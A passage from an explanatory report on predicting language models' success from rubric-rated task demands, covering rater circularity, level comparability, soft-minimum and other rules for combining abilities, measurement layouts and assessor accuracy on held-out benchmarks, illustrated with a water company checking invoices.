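Prunty and colleagues then merged the 16 remaining abilities into eight by grouping those whose demands rose and fell together and averaging each question's ratings within a group. Questions that demanded a lot of one ability often demanded a lot of several others, so a tester couldn't tell which one caused a failure. Zhou and colleagues kept all 18 of their scales, even though abstraction correlated above 0.8 with two others, because a task could conceivably demand a lot of one ability and little of another. Merging makes the ability estimates more stable, but a new task may demand very different amounts of the merged abilities. If it requires level 4 of one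 ability and none of the other in a group of two, the merged demand is 2.

### Language models rating tests for language models

Prunty and colleagues consider whether it is circular to have a language model rate the questions used to test language models, and argue that it isn't because the two roles are separate. The rater sorts questions by following a rubric that contains the judgement of human experts, and nobody is measuring the rater's abilities while it sorts. A rater also doesn't need to be able to answer a question to classify it, just as a librarian can tell an undergraduate physics textbook from a children's book without following the equations.

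The reply would fail if GPT-4o rated as easy whatever it finds easy, because the ratings would then describe GPT-4o and not the questions. Zhou and colleagues' results make this unlikely. Models from Meta and DeepSeek also failed more often as the rated demands rose, and the correct answers came from the benchmarks, not from GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models they tested, but this was also true with two prediction methods that didn't use its ratings. GPT-4o may have been so predictable because Zhou and colleagues had removed the questions on which its own answers were hard to grade.

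A gap in the rubrics would be more worrying than a biased rater. If language models struggle with something that none of the 18 rubrics mentions, a human rater who follows the rubrics will miss it too. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge some gaps, including navigation and images, so their scales don't cover a complaint that comes with a photograph of a meter.

### Is level 4 equally demanding on every scale?

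Zhou and colleagues meant their levels to be comparable. They noticed that roughly one person in 10^(level − 1) could answer the knowledge questions at a given level, and adopted this ratio as a rule of thumb for all the scales. About one person in ten should then succeed at level 2, and one in a thousand at level 4.

Some of the examples given for the levels don't fit the rule. One level 4 example for mind modelling is the Sally–Anne task, a classic test in developmental psychology. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Most children can answer correctly by about age five. The level 4 examples for everyday knowledge include mortgages and property taxes, which far more than one in a thousand adults understand.

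Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, used results from people to check the rule of thumb that success falls by a factor of 10 from each level to the next. They collected questions with known human success rates from two international school assessments, two reasoning tests and a set of questions for checking the reliability of language models, and had a language model rate them with Zhou and colleagues' rubrics. Because the people who took these tests weren't typical of the world's population, the researchers also had language models estimate what share of that population would answer each question correctly. They then calculated the factor for each group of scales.

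| Group of scales | Fall in success per level | Fall from level 2 to level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| Volume | 32-fold | about 1,000-fold |
| Attention | 17-fold | about 290-fold |
| Metacognition | 6.7-fold | 45-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.1-fold | 26-fold |
| Comprehension and expression | almost none | almost none |

The result in the last row is more likely due to the tests than to people finding a play full of double meanings about as easy to understand as a recipe. A test for ordinary 15-year-olds contains few questions that only one person in a thousand could answer, so the top levels are hardly represented. Two of the sources also consist entirely of multiple-choice questions. With four options, about a quarter of people will guess correctly however demanding the question is, which makes the higher levels look easier than they are. For mind modelling, success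 even rose with the level, which Romero and colleagues attribute to having too few examples.

The estimates for the world's population are another weak point. Nobody has observed the true figures, so Romero and colleagues tested the method on a smaller problem, in which the models estimated a whole sample's success rate from that of a subgroup. On one of the reasoning tests, the average error was only 3 to 4 percentage points. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true rates was only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted rates correlated better with the true rates, at about 0.83.

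The factors in the table are too uncertain to use for converting levels between scales. But together with the Sally–Anne example, they give good reason to doubt that a 4 means the same on every scale. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that it does. They say only that a 4 for working memory and a 4 for understanding other minds are each high on their own scale.

None of this affects a prediction from one ability, because the ability level and the demand level are on the same scale. It matters when someone compares scales, for example to say that a model is weaker in attention than in comprehension. Zhou and colleagues' ability estimates already compare scales, since they use only questions on which no other demand has a higher level than the one being measured. If levels 3 and 4 in comprehension are easier than they should be, this rule excludes questions that could have been kept. If level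 4 in volume is harder than it should be, the rule keeps questions that a system may fail because of their length.

### A batch of invoices

Suppose the water company pays a contractor to repair pipes, and a clerk checks the contractor's 60 monthly invoices against the contract. The three-page contract is in plain English. It lists hourly rates, adds 25% for weekend work and takes 10% off any job over £2,000. The company wants to know what checking the invoices would demand of an AI system.

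For verbal comprehension, the task is at level 2, which covers "straightforward messages with basic context", because the contract's conditions are explicit and don't interact much. If a real contract had 40 pages of clauses that modify one another, it would match one of the examples for level 5+, a convoluted legal document with cross-references and nested conditions. The company could then change the task by having a lawyer write a plain summary of the prices once and having the system check the invoices against it. This would bring the demand back down to 2, although any mistake in the summary would affect every invoice.

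Quantitative reasoning is also at level 2. The system has to multiply hours by a rate and add or subtract a percentage, much like taking 20% off the price of a shirt. If the contract charged compound interest on late payments, the level would rise to 3.

Volume depends on what the company counts as one instance. If the clerk needs four minutes per invoice, a single invoice is at level 2. The whole batch takes 240 minutes and is at level 4. The profile of the batch is then 2 for verbal comprehension, 2 for quantitative reasoning and 4 for volume.

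These three levels are a simplification. The rubric for applied knowledge puts terms such as "contract" and "profit" at level 3, and finding the right line in a price list would be at level 2 or 3 for attention. The company can leave out these two demands only if its model's abilities are well above those levels. Mind modelling is at level 0 if the system is only looking for mistakes. If the company also wants it to notice deliberate overcharging, the system has to consider what the contractor is trying to get away with, which is at least level 3.

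Prunty and colleagues think that workplace tasks can rarely be rated this way, because employees have no time to do it and most workplaces have no collection of task instances that a model could rate. Invoices are a favourable case because the company has years of them on file, but it would still need a model to rate them. At the speed of Zhou and colleagues' human raters, rating 60 invoices on 18 scales would take 11 to 22 hours, while the clerk can check all 60 in four hours.

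The company could also lower the volume by giving the system one invoice at a time. If the system handles each invoice correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it has a 55% chance of getting all 60 right. Splitting the batch raises that chance only if the system makes more errors per invoice on long jobs than on short ones. But if the company is willing to correct the occasional wrong invoice, it can treat each invoice as a separate instance, with a volume of 2 and a 99% chance of success.

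## How do several abilities combine into a chance of success?

The 60 invoices, handled as one batch, demand level 2 in verbal comprehension, level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 4 in volume. Suppose the water company's model has ability levels of 4, 4 and 3. The margins, ability minus demand, are 2, 2 and −1. The logistic formula turns one margin into a chance of success, so the company first has to combine its three margins into a single number, z.

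### Averaging the margins or taking the lowest

Under the compensatory rule, z is the average of the margins, (2 + 2 − 1)/3 = 1, which gives a 73% chance of success. The spare levels in reading and arithmetic make up for the missing level in volume. Under the bottleneck rule, z is the lowest margin, −1, so the chance is 27% however well the model reads and calculates.

Prunty and colleagues give an everyday example of each. People who tend to forget planned errands can get by with careful planning, but excellent spatial reasoning won't help someone drive who never learned to operate a car. To cover both cases, they use a formula called the soft minimum:

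z = intercept − (1/t) × log(mean of exp(−t × margin))

The chance of success is again 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The intercept, which is 0 in this example, shifts z by the same amount for every prediction. The number t determines how much the lowest margin counts. With t = 1, exp(−margin) is about 0.14 for each of the two comfortable margins and 2.72 for the shortfall, so the shortfall makes up 91% of the total. The mean of the three values is almost exactly 1 and its logarithm is almost 0, which gives a 50% chance. The formula approaches the average margin as t approaches 0 and the lowest margin as t grows.

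| Rule | z | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.00 | 73% |
| Soft minimum, t = 0.5 | 0.46 | 61% |
| Soft minimum, t = 1 | 0.00 | 50% |
| Soft minimum, t = 2 | −0.45 | 39% |
| Lowest margin | −1.00 | 27% |

These differences are large enough to reverse the company's decision, even though the ability levels and the demands are the same in all three cases. The clerk needs four hours to check the batch by hand. Suppose the clerk needs two hours to confirm whether the model's finished work is right, and redoes the whole batch if it isn't. At 73%, using the model takes the clerk about 3 hours 5 minutes on average, so the company should use it. At 27%, it takes about 4 hours 55 minutes, so the company should not. At 50%, it takes four hours, the same as checking by hand.

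The right rule depends on why the model would fail on a long batch. If it makes occasional arithmetic slips, better arithmetic can compensate for length. Raising the success rate per invoice from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of a perfect batch from 55% to 94%. But if the model loses track of the contract after the fortieth invoice, better arithmetic won't help.

The company can also make the choice of rule matter less by handing over one invoice at a time. Volume then falls to level 2, and the margins become 2, 2 and 1. The average gives an 84% chance of success per invoice, the soft minimum with t = 1 gives 82%, and the lowest margin gives 73%. These estimates are much closer than before because no ability falls short, though the model would still get roughly 10 to 16 of the 60 invoices wrong.

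Averaging can raise the predicted chance of success when a task has more easy demands, even though requiring more doesn't make a task easier. If the batch demanded only volume, the single margin of −1 would give 27% under every rule in the table. Adding two easy demands, reading and arithmetic, raises the prediction to 73% under averaging and 50% under the soft minimum. The prediction therefore depends on how finely the company divides up the abilities. If it split verbal comprehension into two scales, each with a margin of 2, averaging would give 78%. Prunty and colleagues average the margins instead of adding them so that questions with different numbers of demands stay comparable.

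Another version of the bottleneck idea avoids this by converting each margin into its own chance of success and multiplying the chances, as though the model had to pass a separate test for each demand. For the batch, that gives 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.27, or 21%. Each additional demand can only lower the result. If all three margins were 2, the product would be 68%, while every rule in the table would give 88%.

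### Which rule do language models follow?

Educational testing usually uses the compensatory rule, partly for practical reasons. *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (2018), which analyses a physics test for students, explains that a non-compensatory model requires twice as many estimates because each question needs a separate difficulty for every ability. The researchers tried such a model, but the calculation did not converge on an answer. Rubric ratings avoid much of this problem because they supply the separate difficulties in advance.

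There is also good reason to expect that one weak ability can limit success on a whole task. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a rule under which a model has a good chance of success only if it has every required skill, on the grounds that multi-step mathematics often works this way. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) warns that averaging across domains can overstate a system's general competence when a basic ability is weak.

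In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the rules by giving 11 language models 1,040 planning problems, such as working out which actions are possible in a given situation or which situations can ever be reached. They fitted one statistical model with a single planning ability, one with two abilities that add up, and one with two abilities whose chances of success multiply. On answers left out of the fitting, the product rule predicted 86.1% correctly and the other two each predicted 84.7%. The product rule gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 72% (geometric mean), against 70% for the others.

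This is weaker evidence against compensation than it appears. In Huang and colleagues' compensatory model, both abilities have the same weight on every question, so only their sum affects the prediction. Levels of 3 and 1 give the same predictions as levels of 1 and 3. The model therefore amounts to the single-ability model with an extra step, and could hardly have done better than it. *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) sets out the standard compensatory formula, which gives each ability its own weight on each question and might have come closer to the product rule.

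An experiment by Huang and colleagues gives more direct evidence for the bottleneck. A mid-sized Qwen model scored 57% on questions about which situations one can reach. Its score rose to 70% when the researchers supplied a complete list of the reachable situations, while irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. Having to list the situations itself apparently held the model back. But planning puzzles are a narrow kind of work, and in a task like writing a letter to a customer, strength in one ability may do more to make up for weakness in another.

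Given enough data, one can learn the rule instead of choosing it. In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the answers of 3,811 language models to thousands of questions, each labelled with the skills it requires. The network can combine the skills in many ways, but more of a skill never lowers the predicted chance of success. The water company has one model and no results on invoices, so it would have to hope that a rule learned from benchmark questions also holds for its own work.

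### Working backwards from passes and failures

The combining rule also affects how testers measure abilities, because test questions usually require several of them. When a system fails a question, the tester has to work out which ability it lacked. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) presents measurement layouts for this purpose. These are networks of equations that connect a system's abilities and a task's demands to the system's chance of success. Researchers choose the equations from what they know about the task, including whether abilities compensate for one another. The equations can also include noise and biases, such as a preference for turning left.

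A program then infers the abilities using Bayes' rule. It starts with a wide range of possible levels for each ability and, after each result, gives more weight to the levels that made that result likely. Suppose an agent in a simulated arena has to fetch a reward hidden behind a wall. It needs object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of sight) and navigation. Say each ability is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the agent succeeds 90% of the time if it is strong in everything the task requires and 10% otherwise.

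If the agent fails the first task, the probability that its object permanence is weak rises from 50% to 64%, because the chance of failure was 10% if both abilities were strong and 90% in the three other cases. The probability that its navigation is weak rises by the same amount. If the agent then passes a second task that requires only navigation, its navigation is probably strong. Weak object permanence becomes the more likely explanation for the first failure, and its probability rises to 83%. The program can then use these probabilities to predict the result of the next task.

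Real layouts estimate levels instead of choosing between strong and weak, but the reasoning is the same. A layout can be fitted to one system's results, as long as the tasks vary enough to separate the abilities. With too few tasks, the estimates remain uncertain. Burden and colleagues applied a layout to 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which agents search an arena for rewards. They multiplied the chances for navigation and vision, because an agent that can't see the reward gains nothing from moving well. Using 69 tasks, they estimated one agent's navigation level at 2.5 on a scale up to 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of their tasks, the layouts still predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the overall success rate did.

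The true abilities of the contest agents are unknown, so Burden and colleagues also ran a blind test. One team invented 30 agents and simulated their results on a set of object permanence tasks. A second team, which didn't know how the agents worked, tried to infer their abilities and described about 75% of them correctly. The second team was good at finding the single weakness of otherwise capable agents. But it failed to spot "fraudsters", which lacked object permanence and instead used tricks such as going to where the reward was last visible.

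The layout also did badly when an agent's performance depended on something the layout left out. One invented agent had object permanence only in tasks with cups. The layout had no entry for the type of task, so the second team concluded that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms, which appeared in all the other tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error for object permanence was 0.28 across all 30 agents and 0.13 across the 13 that depended only on features in the layout.

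Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had similar trouble with real systems in *Beyond the high score*. They used a layout with a product rule to infer the cooperative abilities of entries in Melting Pot, a contest for groups of AI agents. The predictions were poor for several entries, possibly because the listed demands didn't include what decided success. If the company left attention out of its invoice ratings, a layout could likewise attribute mistakes to arithmetic when they came from reading the wrong line of the price list.

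### Recovering known abilities in a simulation

Prunty and colleagues used a measurement layout with the soft minimum to profile six language models. They first tested the method on 20 synthetic agents with known levels in eight abilities. They simulated each agent's passes and failures on their roughly 19,500 rated questions, estimated the agent's abilities from those results, and judged the method by the correlation, r, between the estimated and true levels.

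When the simulation averaged the margins, recovery was worst for the three abilities that nearly every question demanded, with r between 0.61 and 0.73. If every question demands the same two abilities, an average reveals only their total, so levels of 5 and 3 look the same as levels of 3 and 5. Giving more weight to the lowest margin helps separate the two abilities, because the weaker one then affects different questions from the stronger one. At t = 1, r for the three abilities was between 0.83 and 0.92.

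Prunty and colleagues chose t = 1 because the worst-recovered ability was recovered best at that value, with r = 0.76. That is a sensible way to choose a measuring method, but it doesn't show that abilities combine with t = 1 in real work. We therefore have no more reason to trust the 50% for the batch of invoices than the 73% or the 27%.

They also tested how to handle the intercept. For each agent, they looked at the overall level (its average across the eight abilities) and the shape of its profile (how far each ability lies above or below that average).

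| Intercept | Recovery of shape (r) | Recovery of overall level (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated separately for each agent | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| One estimate shared by all agents | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Set to its true value | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The 0.12 arises because even more test questions wouldn't show whether an agent has high abilities and a low intercept or the reverse. Raising every ability by 1 and lowering the intercept by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged. For the invoices, the margins would become 3, 3 and 0 with an intercept of −1, and the average rule would still give z = 1.

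This doesn't harm predictions as long as the ability levels are used with the intercept from the same fit. If someone copies the levels without the intercept, the predictions can be wrong. For example, if the company's levels of 4, 4 and 3 came from a fit with an intercept of −1, the average rule should give 50% for the batch, but without the intercept it gives 73%.

A shared intercept gives all the agents a common reference point for comparing their overall levels. But the levels then depend on which systems the testers fitted together, so adding or removing one may shift the levels of the others. The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same weakness. So a scale can depend on the systems tested even if the testers rate the demands in advance. The shared intercept also had an advantage in the simulation because all 20 agents had the same true intercept, which may not be the case for real systems.

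A more basic limit of the simulation, which Prunty and colleagues acknowledge, is that they used the same model to generate the results and to fit them. The simulation shows that the method can recover abilities if the soft minimum is correct, but not whether the soft minimum is correct for real tasks.

A tester who assumes the wrong rule for combining abilities can badly misjudge both a system's abilities and its chance of success on other tasks. Suppose a system has levels of 4 in reading and 2 in arithmetic, and the lowest margin decides success. The tester has questions on arithmetic alone, which correctly give a level of 2, and questions that demand level 3 in both abilities. The system passes 27% of the combined questions because its arithmetic is one level short. A tester who assumes averaging needs an average margin of −1 to explain that 27%, and so estimates reading at 2 as well.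 For a task that demands only level 3 reading, the tester would then predict a 27% chance of success when the true chance is 73%. Results on real reading tasks would reveal the mistake, but a simulation that used averaging throughout would not.

### Measuring one ability at a time

Zhou and colleagues fit a separate curve for each ability, so they don't need a rule for combining abilities when they measure them. But for each curve they exclude only questions that have a higher demand on another scale. A question that demands only logical reasoning, at level 5, therefore counts the same as a question at level 5 on all 18 scales, though the second is surely harder for any system that is weak in one of the other abilities.

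Suppose that a system has a level of 7 in logical reasoning but only 3 in attention, and that the lowest margin decides success. With a slope of 1, it passes 88% of the questions that demand level 5 in logical reasoning alone and 12% of those that also demand level 5 in attention. If the test has equally many of each, the success rate at level 5 is 50%, and the measured logical reasoning level is about 5 instead of 7. A company that looked only at the logical reasoning curve would underestimate the system's chance of success on a pure logic task and overestimate it on a task that also demanded level 5 in attention.

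Questions with slightly unequal demands cause a similar problem. If a question demands level 5 in logical reasoning and level 4 in attention, it counts only towards logical reasoning. If the system fails because of its attention, the failure wrongly lowers its measured level of logical reasoning and is left out of the attention curve.

A varied collection of questions will reduce both problems. But the company still can't tell from separate curves how likely success is with margins of 2, 2 and −1. To predict success on a new question, Zhou and colleagues therefore train an assessor, a separate model that takes all 18 demand levels as input and learns from past results how they combine.

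## How accurate are these predictions on unfamiliar tasks?

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate assessor for each of their 15 language models. The weakest model, Babbage-002, answered 10% of the 16,108 questions correctly, and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, answered 84%. Each assessor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A tree sorts questions into small groups of similar questions by a series of conditions, for example whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3, and then whether the answer is easy to guess. The tree's prediction for a new question is the model's success rate in the group where the question lands.

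Each assessor uses the question's demand levels and unguessability but not the model's ability levels, so the experiment mainly tests whether demand ratings predict success.

Two rival assessors used the text of the question rather than its demands. One averages the embeddings of the words (lists of numbers that represent their meanings) and feeds the result to a random forest. The other is Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model fine-tuned (trained further) to predict whether the tested model would succeed. Training a demand-based assessor took about 4 seconds on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning the Llama model took 300 hours on a specialised chip.

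### Three tests

In the easiest test, the researchers split the questions into ten parts, trained each assessor on nine and had it predict the results on the tenth, so it had already seen other questions from the same tasks. In a harder test, they withheld whole tasks from the collection's 63, and in the hardest, whole benchmarks from its 20. The water company's position is closer to the hardest test, because it has not tested its model on any complaints. If it had tested the model on last month's complaints, predicting the results on this month's would resemble the easiest test.

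The table shows average AUROC from Zhou and colleagues' preprint, with average calibration error in brackets. The averages give more weight to stronger models. The figures repeated in the final version, in *Nature*, are the same. AUROC is the probability that an assessor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed success rates. If a model succeeds on 76% of the questions that an assessor gives an 80% chance of success, the gap for those questions is 0.04.

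| Test | Demand levels | Fine-tuned model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.81 (0.03) |
| Held-out tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.74 (0.05) |
| Held-out benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.69 (0.12) | 0.48 (0.11) |

On new questions, the fine-tuned model had a higher AUROC than the demand-level predictor for 10 of the 15 language models, but never by more than 0.016. It was ahead for only two on held-out tasks and for none on held-out benchmarks. Demand levels are therefore no better than the fine-tuned model at ranking questions from familiar tasks, but they are better at ranking questions from unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. They also give more accurate probabilities in all three tests.

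The 0.48 for word embeddings is worse than chance, and the figure for Llama-3.1-405B was 0.39. This may be because withholding an easy benchmark lowers the average success rate in the remaining data, so an assessor that has learned little beyond that average will predict too low a success rate on the easy benchmark. Withholding a hard benchmark raises the average, and the assessor's prediction will then be too high.

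Suppose the company's model would handle 160 of 200 complaints well and 40 badly, and the company gives it the 100 that an assessor ranks as most likely to go well. If the company chose 100 at random instead, about 20 would go badly. An assessor with an AUROC of 0.84 would reduce that to about 5, and one with 0.75 to about 9, assuming that its scores for good and bad cases follow bell curves of equal width. Even the weaker predictions would therefore be useful, provided they were as accurate on complaints as on benchmarks.

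### Where "88% accuracy" comes from

The *Nature* paper gives no accuracy figure for its assessors. The 88% accuracy that some popular accounts report is probably GPT-4o's AUROC on new questions, which was 0.882, the highest of the 15 models. AUROC and accuracy can differ widely. Predicting failure every time for Babbage-002 would give 90% accuracy but an AUROC of only 0.5, because the prediction would be the same for every question.

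A plot in the supplement to Zhou and colleagues' paper shows how many of the predictions for GPT-4o fell into each tenth of the probability scale. From this, one can estimate that about 83% of the predictions would be right if every probability above 50% counted as a prediction of success. Predicting success every time would be right for 71% of the questions, because GPT-4o scored 71%. Both figures are for new questions from familiar tasks, so neither applies to a new kind of work.

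Another reason for caution about the 0.88 is that much of the assessor's success on new questions might come from telling hard benchmarks from easy ones. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 27% on a chemistry benchmark to 99% on one about calculating dates. Suppose a predictor gave every question GPT-4o's average success rate on the benchmark it came from. It couldn't tell a hard chemistry question from an easy one, but its AUROC would still be about 0.81 if each of the 20 benchmarks supplied the same number of questions.

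This shortcut isn't available for a held-out benchmark, because the assessor has no data on the success rate there. It can still infer from the demand levels that a chemistry benchmark is harder than one about dates. That would help the company decide whether to use the model for complaints. It may help less in choosing which complaints to give the model, because they all belong to one task and could have similar demand levels. An AUROC calculated within each task would be more informative for that choice, and probably lower.

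Calibration error can also be lower on a mixture of tasks than on any one of them. If an assessor predicts 70% for two benchmarks and the true rates are 50% and 90%, pooling the questions cancels the errors. An average error of 0.04 on held-out benchmarks therefore doesn't mean the prediction for a particular new task will be within four percentage points of the true rate.

### Why the predictions get worse

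The average decline conceals a large difference between models. These are the AUROCs of the demand-based assessors for five of them:

| Model | Questions answered correctly | New questions | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 68% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| OpenAI o1 | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 77% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
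| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 56% | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

The last three are reasoning models, and their AUROCs were about 0.1 lower on held-out benchmarks than on held-out tasks. The drop was less than 0.03 for GPT-4o and the large Llama model. The leading models of 2026 also reason before answering, so o1's 0.71 is probably a better guide to them than the overall average of 0.75.

Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. The first is that the 63 tasks cover only some of the possible combinations of demands, so a withheld benchmark may contain combinations that were missing from the assessor's training data. Tešić and colleagues similarly note that the weights an assessor learns would change if the distribution of test instances changed. The second reason is that the collection has few extremely hard questions, so the assessor has few failures by the strongest models to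 learn from. Zhou and colleagues expect that, with better coverage, predictions for new benchmarks would be as good as those for new questions.

That may be too optimistic for reasoning models. The gaps in coverage were the same for all 15 models, so they don't by themselves explain why prediction accuracy fell more for the reasoning models. A shortage of hard questions could explain the drop for o1, but not for the 7B DeepSeek model, which failed 44% of the questions and still had the lowest AUROC on held-out benchmarks. How these models fail seems to vary between benchmarks in a way that the demand levels don't capture.

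In a supplementary experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained assessors on only three inputs: atypicality, volume and unguessability. On held-out benchmarks, these assessors reached an AUROC of 0.74 for GPT-4o, but only 0.57 to 0.62 for the six reasoning models. So GPT-4o is predictable partly because it does worse on questions that are long, unfamiliar or hard to guess. Reasoning models may be less affected by these features, which would make their failures harder to predict.

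The rule for combining demands also matters more for reasoning models. Replacing the random forest with logistic regression, which adds up the demands with a fixed weight for each, hardly changed the AUROC on held-out benchmarks for GPT-4o (0.81 instead of 0.83) but lowered it from 0.71 to 0.61 for o1. This is some evidence against a purely compensatory rule, though a forest can also do better because it doesn't assume that each additional level on a scale matters equally.

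Held-out benchmarks are also less unfamiliar than the term suggests. The 20 benchmarks come from nine papers, and several are similar. For example, TimeQA, TempReason and MenatQA all test reasoning about when events happened, so an assessor that has never seen TimeQA may have trained on the other two. All 20 also passed the same selection rules. A chemistry benchmark is new to an assessor trained on law exams, but both consist of self-contained questions with one right answer. Customer complaints differ from both in more ways than the two differ from each other, and evidence from actual work has to be considered separately.

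### Predicting from the ability levels themselves

If someone has a model's ability profile but not its results on thousands of questions, they can't train an assessor. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tried a formula that needs no training. It takes the margin on each of the 18 scales, converts it into a chance of success with the logistic formula and a slope of 1, and adds the chance of guessing the answer as a nineteenth value. It then combines the 19 values, p₁ to p₁₉, with a generalised mean:

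S = ((p₁^r + p₂^r + … + p₁₉^r) / 19)^(1/r)

With r = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lower values of r give more weight to the lowest chances. The researchers tried r = 1, r = 0.25 and the geometric mean, which the formula approaches as r nears 0. Setting r = 0.25 gave the best AUROC, averaging 0.757, which is well above chance. The same formula reached 0.70 with demand ratings based on Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals.

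The formula's 0.757 is about the same as the trained assessors' 0.75 on held-out benchmarks, but the comparison favors the formula because its ability levels and the choice of r both came from results on the same collection of questions it was tested on. Zhou and colleagues report no test of the formula on held-out tasks or benchmarks.

Its probabilities are also much less accurate, with an average calibration error of 0.106. An open question that nobody could guess shows why. If a model is three levels above the demand on all 18 scales, the formula gives it only a 77% chance of success, because the guessing term is 0. If the model is three levels short on one of those scales, the formula still gives it 68%, because the other 17 values dilute the shortfall. The formula ranks the two cases correctly, but a company that took the 68% literally could be badly disappointed. The formula is better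 suited to sorting tasks from most to least promising.

### Beyond level 5

By 2026, the leading models scored above 5 on every ability scale, and the rubrics have no separate levels beyond that point. This affects predictions of these models' performance on both hard and easy work.

The ratings don't separate hard tasks that the model can do from hard tasks that it can't, because under the rubrics all tasks at level 5 and above get the same rating, 5+. A model with an ability level of 7 and a slope of 1 has an 88% chance of success at level 5, 50% at level 7 and 12% at level 9. If three tasks at these levels are alike in their other demands, a random forest will give them the same probability, based on the level 5 questions in its training data. For the level 9 task, this probability could be wrong by more than 70 percentage points.

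Easy tasks raise a different problem, because a strong model fails so few questions that grading mistakes can make up a large share of its recorded failures. Zhou and colleagues checked 100 of the automatic verdicts by hand and found 98 correct. If 2% of all verdicts were wrong and a current model really answered 97% of the questions correctly, the data would show a failure rate of about 4.9%, and 40% of the recorded failures would be grading mistakes. An assessor trained on these data would partly learn to predict the grader's mistakes.

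The water company's complaints mostly demand level 2 or 3, which is well within the scales. But an assessor for a leading model would probably give nearly every complaint a high chance of success. These predictions may be correct on average, but the company still couldn't tell which few complaints would go wrong. The causes of those failures would have little to do with demand levels, and more questions at the top of the scales wouldn't reveal them.

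In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics for hard tasks, running from 5 to 10 or above, to rate the questions that the current rubrics place in the top category. The existing ratings would remain valid. The researchers prefer this to a single ten-level rubric, which they think would be too difficult for both human and machine raters.

### Other ways to predict success

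Demand ratings predicted better than the two black-box methods, but those baselines were fairly weak. One averaged word embeddings, which discards word order, so "the customer owes the company" and "the company owes the customer" get the same representation. The other was a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, whereas the demand ratings came from GPT-4o, a much more capable model. Some of the advantage may therefore come from GPT-4o's better understanding of the questions rather than from the scales. When Zhou and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rate the demands, the predictions became moderately worse. A fairer baseline would be a strong language model given the question and a sample of the tested model's past results.

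Earlier black-box assessors had some success on familiar kinds of questions. In one experiment that Zhou and colleagues describe, a small language model predicted a larger one's results well enough to reject nearly half of the larger model's failures without running it. They also note that such assessors generally predict poorly on new kinds of questions, which fits their own results.

Another approach uses the model's internal activity. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained simple linear predictors, called probes, on this activity after a language model had read a mathematics or programming question but before it started to answer. The study found that the activity contains an estimate of the model's own chance of success, and that the difficulty it encodes differs systematically from human judgements. If so, rubrics written by people will miss some of what makes a question hard for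 a particular model. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

The same work used its probes for routing, which means sending each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. A router can work well with inaccurate probabilities as long as it ranks the models correctly. If it estimates two models' chances at 90% and 80% when the true chances are 70% and 60%, it still picks the better one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that demand-based assessors would make good routers, especially for unfamiliar questions, but they present this as a possible application, not a result.

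The easiest method is to describe the task and ask the language model how good it would be at it. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested this on tasks in which a model estimates the probability of an outcome for an individual, and found that the models' ratings of their own skill were comparatively unreliable predictors of success. Performance also varied greatly between tasks based on the same dataset, so knowing the subject matter did little to help predict it. For instance, a model that predicts well which customers will pay late might be poor at predicting which will move house. People aren't necessarily better judges. In a study by Nicholas Carlini that Zhou and colleagues cite, human forecasts of GPT-4's performance were only marginally better than chance.

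Researchers have also looked for ways to test a model on fewer questions. *Scales++* (2025) uses GPT-4o's demand ratings to choose a small subset of a benchmark's questions, and other researchers have used earlier models' results to shorten the test. These methods help with testing a new model on known questions, but the company needs to predict how a known model will do on new work.

The company could try the model on a few complaints. If the model handles 15 out of 20 well, its true success rate on such complaints is probably between 53% and 89%. With 75 out of 100, the range narrows to between 66% and 82%. Unlike an assessor's prediction, this estimate doesn't depend on how closely complaints resemble exam questions. But it assigns the same chance of success to every complaint, so the company can't use it to decide which ones to leave to the clerk. The company could combine the two methods,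 using the trial to estimate the overall rate and demand ratings to rank the complaints. The 20 results would also provide a first, rough check of the ranking.

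## Does one have to understand what an ability means to use its score?

Zhou and colleagues use random forests as assessors, and the names of the scales are not among the inputs. Renaming logical reasoning "scale 7" and social cognition "scale 12" would not change the predictions. The water company might therefore wonder whether it has to know what logical reasoning is or can treat the ratings as columns of numbers that happen to predict success.

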